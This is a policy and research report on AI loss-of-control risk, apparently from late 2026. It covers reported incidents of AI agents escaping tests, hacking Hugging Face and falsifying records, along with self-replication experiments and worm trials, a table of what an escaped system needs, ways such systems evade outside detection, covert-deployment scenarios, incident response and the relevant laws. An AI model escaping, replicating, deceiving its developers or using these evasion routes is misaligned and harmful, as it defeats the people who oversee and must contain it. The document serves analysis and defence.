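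Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is an example of the first measure, and a company could run a similar test on its own reviewers every month. The last measure is much harder to use. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no outside reference point for how well an economy or government serves people, and do not know how to distinguish AI that helps people make decisions from AI that replaces their influence.

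User satisfaction is a particularly poor measure of such harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Some users, for example, asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users rated conversations with moderate or severe risk higher than average, so a company that tracked only ratings could mistake the problem for a success.

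Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. Their method measures only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did afterwards. Researchers can still use it to look for a slow failure across many conversations without waiting for an incident.

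### Whether institutions will adapt

People have handed work to clerks, contractors and machines for centuries, and institutions have usually found ways to keep control. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this history. According to Jedlička, they include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements, changes in public attitudes and open conflict. Jedlička believes a society sliding towards catastrophe would probably meet meaningful opposition.

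A year earlier, Kulveit and colleagues gave a reason why history may be a poor guide to AI. Earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left people with other work that only they could do. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI may take over both. It could also weaken the ways people have resisted in the past. A strike is less effective if a company can replace the strikers with AI, and a protest is less effective if the police no longer depend on human officers who might refuse an order.

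Jedlička raises a strong objection to the claim that disempowerment will proceed smoothly, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can still intervene. But the objection is not a reason to expect a good outcome. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. Opposition also depends on people noticing the problem while they can still act, which is harder when nothing has obviously gone wrong.

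Claude Code's auto mode is a small example of adaptation. Anthropic noticed that people were approving almost everything, measured how much these reviewers missed, and gave most of the checking to a classifier that caught far more. The change probably makes Claude Code safer, but it also moves thousands of small decisions from people to an AI system. A company that counted only accidents would see the improvement but not the transfer of authority.

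## Whether an escaped system could be found and stopped

Auto mode and similar monitors watch an agent on its operator's own systems. If an agent escapes and keeps running elsewhere, other people have to find it, and its operator may be unable to shut it down.

None of the 2026 escapes described above went that far. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but the model behind them still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending its tests. To keep running after such a shutdown, a system would need other computers to run its model on.

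### What an escaped system would need

| Need | Possible source | Who could cut it off | When that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable model | Access through a company that runs one, or a copy of the weights | The company, by closing the account | The system has its own copy |
| Computing power | Rented servers, hacked servers, perhaps many cheap devices | Cloud companies and the machines' owners | The owners don't notice, or there are too many of them |
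| Money or stolen accounts | Online work, theft, other people's logins | Banks, payment firms, whoever issued the login | The system uses hacked machines and pays for nothing |
| Time undetected | Activity that looks ordinary | Security teams and victims | Nobody is looking |

Running an agent costs little. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent would use about $75 of model access a day. A server that can run a smaller model costs $1 to $2 an hour, or at most $48 a day. Identity checks may be a bigger obstacle than price. In 2025, *RepliBench* tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering the separate skills needed for replication. The models could rent servers and copy weights out of lightly guarded systems but struggled to pass identity checks.

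### The evidence on replication

The models tested in *RepliBench* also had trouble keeping a copy running reliably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar pattern in the third quarter of 2025, when the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but weak at copying themselves and persisting. AISI cautioned that even a perfect score on its tests would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

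In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the whole sequence by instructing agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, while Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in two of 36. The Claude models had no access to their own weights and copied a Qwen model instead, so their results measure skill at the task but do not show that Claude could escape.

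In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. The copying took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody helped the model after the first instruction.

The targets were easy because each had one deliberate weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the agent where the weakness was. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. That is probably true in an ordinary office, but Air and colleagues note that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, and those are the places with suitable hardware.

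A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) described a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, controlled by a model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). The researchers released it in an isolated virtual network. Individual copies often failed to break in, but others kept trying until one succeeded. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises 15 week-long trials, in which the worm copied itself to about 20 of 33 machines on average. It also exploited three security holes that became public only after the model's training data ended.

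This network was deliberately vulnerable too, and the researchers did not try to make the worm stealthy. Familiar defences still stop such a worm from spreading. Owners can divide a network into separate parts, fix known security flaws, cancel stolen logins and disconnect infected machines.

The newest evidence concerns cheap household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026) reports that a small model set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware. A much larger model, GLM-5.2, could complete a simplified version of the whole replication sequence.

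Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 spread across eight simulated devices in four of five trials. However, GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout, and the model it installed on the devices was far smaller. No model small enough for such devices has completed the sequence alone.

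The devices are also slow. Fifteen television boxes, at about $55 each, together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. Bollinger and colleagues assume that a very active agent produces 5 million a day, which would take more than 2,000 boxes at the same rate. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a system might take days to double in number. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026 if past progress continues, and think small replicators could follow soon after.

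Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this is. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, thought a system spread across many devices with no central service might be hard to contain.

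### Whether copies would spread faster than people remove them

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. That average is

R = attempts per day × chance of success × days before removal.

Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and that a copy at the third stage of a chain succeeded about 6% of the time. At one attempt an hour, each copy would make 24 × 0.06 = 1.44 new copies per day, so defenders would have to remove copies within about 17 hours to keep R below 1. A 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant put the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days. If copies survived that long, R would be about 14.

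This assumes that every attempt reaches a machine with a weakness and enough computing power. If only one attempt in 20 does, R falls to about 0.7 and the copies die out, even if detection takes 10 days. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle today, so the scarcity of targets may currently protect people better than detection does. The work on household devices matters because a capable model that could run on them would have far more targets.

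### Who could see an escaped system from outside

Bollinger and colleagues asked how people without access to a developer's records could notice a system that had escaped human control. They identified 12 observable traces of such a system, drawing on published research and 14 interviews with experts in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. They graded each trace by how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. The table shows six of them.

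| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users share, showing manipulation or disobedience | High | High |
| Doing far more than a task needs, or using great skill for a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run frontier models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other servers | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
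| Reports in public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Nonstop activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

Only the two traces at the top of the table got a high grade for both. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 shared conversations from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming. But those systems had users who could publish what they saw, and an escaped system might have none.

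The interviewees had most confidence in detecting escaped systems by monitoring traffic to the companies that run frontier models. One interviewee said that running such a model takes at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and that some models need 72 or more. Few companies can provide this at scale, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send its requests to one of them. The interviewee called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

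These companies are well placed to cut an agent off, but they would find it harder to recognise one. Millions of ordinary programs send them requests, so an agent with a stolen account could look like any other customer. Some providers also let business customers turn off logging of requests and answers. An outsider can usually see only that one computer contacted another.

The method fails completely when a system runs its own copy of a model on a local machine, because the system sends no requests to a provider. Bollinger and colleagues judge that such a system would leave almost no traces visible from outside. The Qwen models in the Palisade tests ran locally, so the most trusted way of detecting an escaped system would miss the kind of replication for which there is the best evidence.

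Several interviewees were not very worried about local machines, because models that run on consumer hardware reasoned so poorly. Anthropic's October experiments, which came after the interviews, weaken this reassurance but do not remove it, since small models still made mistakes when they had to combine the steps.

The only outside sign of a local agent may be a report from a stranger who has dealt with it. Bollinger and colleagues found that nobody in government or industry has committed to investigating such reports.

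### A covert deployment inside an AI company

A misaligned system might not need to escape, because an AI company already has the models and computing power that the system would otherwise have to find elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 she argued, speaking for herself, that leading agents would probably be able within six months to set up a lasting deployment inside an AI company without its knowledge. She thought it plausible that this could eventually lead to a takeover.

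The table separates what people have observed from what Cotra extrapolates or assumes.

| Step in the argument | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents meant to be separate find one another and work together | Observed | About 700 agents joined the July attack |
| Agents hide what they do | Partly observed | Some falsified parts of their records, but to fool an automatic scorer |
| Agents can keep a hidden deployment running by about February 2027 | Extrapolated | The jump in scale and ambition since the cheating known six months earlier |
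| Newer models join the deployment and help hide it | Assumed | No observed case |
| The company hands over so much work that the deployment controls it and its future models | Assumed | AI already does much of the work, but control is a further step |
| Governments and armies depend on these models, which lets the deployment seize power | Assumed | No direct evidence |

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a test in which AISI placed Mythos Preview in the middle of sabotage that was already under way. The model continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models, usually covertly, but did not start any itself. A new model that inherited a hidden project might therefore continue it even if it would never have started one. However, testers wrote these scenarios, and none involved a real deployment that lasted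 for months.

Anthropic concluded that the models in its own incidents had kept to their assigned tasks, and an agent like that gains little from a deployment that outlasts the task. However, some of OpenAI's agents accepted failure at their own tasks to help the group, and the agents' projects continued after individual agents had stopped. Anthropic's finding is therefore reassuring about the models it studied, but it doesn't show what another company's models would do.

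Cotra also thinks that the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had tried. Nobody has tested this, and companies are now looking for such behaviour. Her six-month forecast covers what agents could do, not whether they will do it. The full scenario also requires all of the later steps to happen. Nobody has measured how likely each step is, but if each of the last four had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. That would make the full scenario unlikely, though 6% is still a very high risk of losing control of the world's most powerful institutions.

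### An emergency response, step by step

Responders first need to agree on how serious an incident is. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a scale from level 0, where nobody has observed any warning signs, to level 5, where corrections no longer work and harm is widespread. It lists seven signs to watch for, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

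The Hugging Face attack shows that an incident can be hard to place on the scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it involved concealment and measurable harm, which belong to level 4. If a plan ties each action to a level, people could lose hours arguing about which level applies.

Suppose that copies of a downloadable model are running on hacked servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, as in the Palisade demonstration, and that the servers belong to three cloud companies. The response would go roughly as follows.

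1. **Confirm.** A security team notices that a server is running a model nobody installed. It has to work out whether the intruder is a person, ordinary malware or an agent, and whether there are other copies. Hugging Face had to do this without knowing whose agent it was, and with a downloadable model there may be no developer who has the records.
2. **Isolate.** Each cloud company can disconnect its own servers but not anyone else's. If they clean three servers and leave the fourth for a day, the last copy has time to spread again, since the original chain took less than three hours. They would have to act almost simultaneously.
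3. **Revoke credentials.** Only the organisation that issued a password or access key can cancel it. If the system relies on a company's model, that company can also cut off every copy at once, which is probably the most powerful step available. It is no use against copies that carry their own weights.
4. **Notify.** The companies warn other possible victims and the authorities. This comes fourth only on paper, because others can't isolate their machines until they know about the problem. After Anthropic discovered its model's false murder tip, it took nine days to tell the police.
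5. **Restore.** Owners rebuild their machines from backups made before the break-in and fix the hole. If the intruder was there for 10 days, all backups from those 10 days are suspect. Nobody can prove that no copy is left, so someone has to decide when to stop looking.

Someone can carry out each step on one machine or account, but nobody in this example has authority over the whole response. A government can generally compel only companies in its jurisdiction, and four governments would have to agree quickly about a threat that some of their officials may not understand. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' institute ran two exercises that simulated a loss of control and found a gap in knowledge about the consequences.

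Several proposals would help prepare for an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues want each developer to decide in advance who may order a shutdown, and Stix and colleagues want companies and governments to agree on emergency plans. Verma and Tkeshelashvili would put more weight on live monitoring, incident handling and permission to operate that must be renewed. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring network that is independent of any one country and works with national AI safety institutes. Such a network could make the confirm and notify steps much faster, but it would still have to persuade someone else to disconnect the server in Finland.

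### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. It can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it has no access to the copies on other people's disks. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it, 100 people still have it, and any of them can make more copies.

An update doesn't solve the problem either, because users can keep the old version. They can also remove the safety training. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 8,608 collections of modified models, which people had downloaded about 43 million times. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

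Developers cannot withdraw these models once they are published, so they have to decide beforehand whether a model would be safe in anyone's hands, with its safeguards removed and with tools that do not exist yet. Tests before release are a weak basis for a permanent decision, especially when the danger is a rare failure. Air and colleagues also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have relaxed their rules on replication. OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on whether a model can replicate, and Anthropic has dropped replication from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards.

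Other people can still restrict a published model's access to the computers it needs. The most capable models require large servers, so cloud companies can refuse to run one that has proved dangerous, and owners can secure their machines against it. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, which gives defenders time to prepare for an ability they have already seen in closed ones. But that time can be very short. In the Palisade tests, published in early May 2026, the downloadable Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March.

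## Which laws reach these failures

Developers of the most capable AI models already have legal duties in the European Union and California, and will soon have them in New York and Illinois. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and others have signed, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar to SB 53.

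The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce them for another year (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fines. The California entries in the table come from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's deadline and fines, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

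| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027; yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| What triggers a duty | Providing a model with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developing such models; New York's threshold is also $500 million |
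| Internal use | Disputed before a model reaches the market | Covered | Confidential risk assessments go to the state |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No definition, but "evading the control" of a developer or user is one route to catastrophe | Same definition of an incident as California |
| Reportable incident | A failure that leads to death, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights | Three kinds that require actual harm, and one that requires deception of the developer | As in California |
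| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours in New York |
| Power to stop a model | The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market | None | None in the incident rules |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation in New York |

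For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

### What the definitions leave out

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also has to send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. These summaries are a much less detailed version of the reports Charnock and colleagues want. The company only has to summarise "any assessment" it makes, and the law sets no minimum standard for one. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind can encourage companies to assess less.

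The definition of an incident also has a high threshold. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. By then the thief may have made copies that nobody can retrieve.

The state laws barely cover slow failures. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". If an agent's updates slowly used up a power grid's reserve, the resulting blackout might qualify, but the updates themselves would not. A hospital whose doctors gradually lost their skill at detecting tumours would have no single incident to report.

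The EU's definition is broader because it includes failures that lead to harm "directly or indirectly" and has no billion-dollar threshold, but someone still has to identify an incident. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, including some that help run critical infrastructure, require human oversight. These rules could apply to the power company's agent, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

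### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

Suppose all four laws had been fully in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the state laws, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. It has three elements.

First, a model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which makes it easier to argue that they used deceptive techniques. But the deception was mainly aimed at an automatic scorer, and it is unclear whether a scorer counts as either a control or monitoring.

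The deception must also have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this condition as excluding OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer.

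Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because a break-in with limited damage is far less severe than mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI's later description of the incident as a warning shot supports a duty to report, but all three elements must hold and each is open to dispute, so a duty in California, New York or Illinois is doubtful.

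The attack fits the EU's definition much better. Agents copied private data, which may infringe a fundamental right, and the code of practice lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that a company must report within five days. It is less clear whether the Act applied at all, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and neither model in the attack was on sale at the time.

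Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. Legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, quoted in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market.

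The Commission disagrees, but has given two versions of its position. It told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Under this narrower reading, the AI Office has no authority over a test until the model has escaped, which is the outcome it would want to prevent.

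### Whether a report could have prevented the attack

The reporting deadlines depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests on 20 July, but its staff had seen agents using a shared message board on 27 June. The table gives the deadline for each starting point.

| Law | Duty to report the attack | Deadline counted from 20 July | Deadline counted from 27 June |
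|---|---|---|---|
| EU (5 days) | Probable, if the Act applies to the test | 25 July | 2 July |
| New York (72 hours) | Doubtful | 23 July | 30 June |
| California (15 days) | Doubtful | 4 August | 12 July |

Every deadline, counted from 20 July, falls after OpenAI stopped the agents and told the public. A report could have informed officials and helped other companies check their systems, but could not have prevented the attack.

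These laws probably did not require a report about what staff saw in June, because the harm had not happened yet. If they had, and the deadlines were counted from 27 June, New York's report would have been due on 30 June and the EU's on 2 July, before agents took Hugging Face's secrets on 11 July. California's would have been due on 12 July, a day too late. To prevent the theft, an official would also have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed, and have the authority to act.

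California's officials would have had no such authority. The AI Office can remove a model from the market, but that doesn't help with a research model that was never for sale. An order to cut the test off from the internet would have been more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify whether they could impose such restrictions until a company fixes its safety problems.

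In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the AI Act required. If OpenAI had recognised the incident at once and reported it within five days, the Commission would have known about it at least five weeks before the theft at Hugging Face. The duty to report already existed, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

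Another case shows how a company's classification of an incident affects what it reports. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated this as misalignment, whereas it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident. The code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident fits neither category neatly. OpenAI eventually filed a report with the Commission, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a spokesperson would not reveal when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly.

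### What regulators did

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, decided that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". A deputy director said so at a legislative hearing on 10 August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

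Other officials relied on their general powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, describes a group of states that asked the company for more information. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

In Europe, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says some covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, while more than 30 companies received questions about training data and copyright.

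*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Such requests can lead to an evaluation of the model itself. Evaluators need access to the model, however, and *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders.

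On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory could apply even if the companies reported on time, but the research exemption could still defeat it. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers. It had not found a violation or imposed a fine.

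### The companies' own frameworks

Many of these duties depend on what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In California, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework. If it breaks its own rules, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The law lists the topics a framework must address but lets the company choose most of the thresholds and safeguards.

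METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that 12 companies had published by December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only Naver and xAI listed loss of control by name among their main threats, while Google DeepMind listed misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic focused on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that do AI research, which can contribute to loss of control but are distinct from it. Developers have less choice under EU rules, because the code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must assess.

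The frameworks also treat internal use unevenly. In the version METR examined, OpenAI promised strong safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capability. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. Below that level, a model used only inside the company needed security controls but not the full set of safeguards. This is a serious gap for a company that trains research models it doesn't plan to sell.

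A vague promise is hard to enforce. In February 2026 the AI watchdog the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the high-risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, and Midas said OpenAI had not added the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said Midas had misread the framework but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". A court would have to settle what the framework required before it could decide whether OpenAI had complied.

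SB 53 also lets companies weaken their promises without anyone's approval, though a company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. The law gives a careful company some reason to promise less, because the company can be fined for breaking any promise it makes.

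### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. Brookings, a US think tank, says California is starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation without halting a valuable technology. Reports cost companies less than delaying a product, and companies can change their safeguards as models change. SB 53 also protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

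The events of 2026 are good evidence that disclosure is useful. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to discover its own models' break-ins, and Google has since disclosed that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test. But US law may not have required OpenAI's announcement. A company could probably have kept quiet, and others would have had less reason to check their own models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that lawmakers should expand the existing laws.

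California's reports also contain little information and reach few people. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether the event involved internal use. The public cannot request the reports, although the state will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Secrecy is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it makes other developers less likely to recognise the same problem.

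Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected events, security failures and signs of dangerous abilities, even if nobody has been harmed. They would let companies send a short notice first and a full account later, so that staff could focus on stopping the incident. They would also give agencies the power to investigate and to adjust the rules. Under such a system, OpenAI might have had to report the agents' use of the message board in June.

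SB 53 includes a yearly review, starting in 2027, of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. The review does not include the definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to amend that itself. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

The main criticism is that disclosure alone does not prevent failures. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk. Uuk and colleagues call monitoring after release necessary but insufficient for the most severe losses of control, because people might not be able to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it.

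California nearly adopted a stronger law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Mission Local reports that the bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an early draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to keep that ability. The final law dropped the disclosure requirement.

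Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A shutdown requirement would probably have made little difference, since OpenAI could already stop its agents. Audits might have helped more. An auditor examining OpenAI's hacking tests could have noticed that the agents' reasoning wasn't monitored and that the tests shared a server that had a route to the internet.

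### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure in July, members of both parties proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

By early December, Congress had three broader proposals before it, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most on how early and how deeply the government could intervene:

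- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

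Approval before release would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance, since they could have seen the message board in May or June. But they would have needed access to internal tests, the expertise to understand what the agents were doing, and the authority to stop them. Liability would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim for its losses and OpenAI a stronger reason to secure its tests. A limit on capability growth might have given staff more time to find the hole in OpenAI's server before they tested a model able to exploit it.

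## How fast capability grows and how fast institutions respond

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, and AI models would keep improving in the meantime. A safeguard that people build after the first sign of a problem can prevent an irreversible failure only if it is working before the failure happens.

### Lag, window and growth

The response lag has four parts: noticing the problem, deciding what to do, building the capacity to do it, and waiting for the measure to take effect. Suppose researchers show in January that a new model can evade a common type of monitor. A regulator takes one month to notice, five to agree on a rule and eight to hire and train inspectors, then gives companies four months to comply, so the lag is 18 months. If anyone can download an equally capable model by October, the rule comes nine months too late to affect that model's release.

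The regulator could do much of this work in advance. If a rule already required certain safeguards for any model that can evade the monitor, and trained inspectors were available, the lag would be only five months. But the regulator would have to choose the trigger and the safeguards before knowing much about the danger. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

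Growth in capability makes a long lag worse. If capability doubles every d months, a rule that takes L months to arrive meets systems that are more capable than those its authors studied by a factor of

2^(L ÷ d).

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. If institutions take 18 months to respond, that length would grow by a factor of about 6 at the slower rate and about 23 at the faster one before they do.

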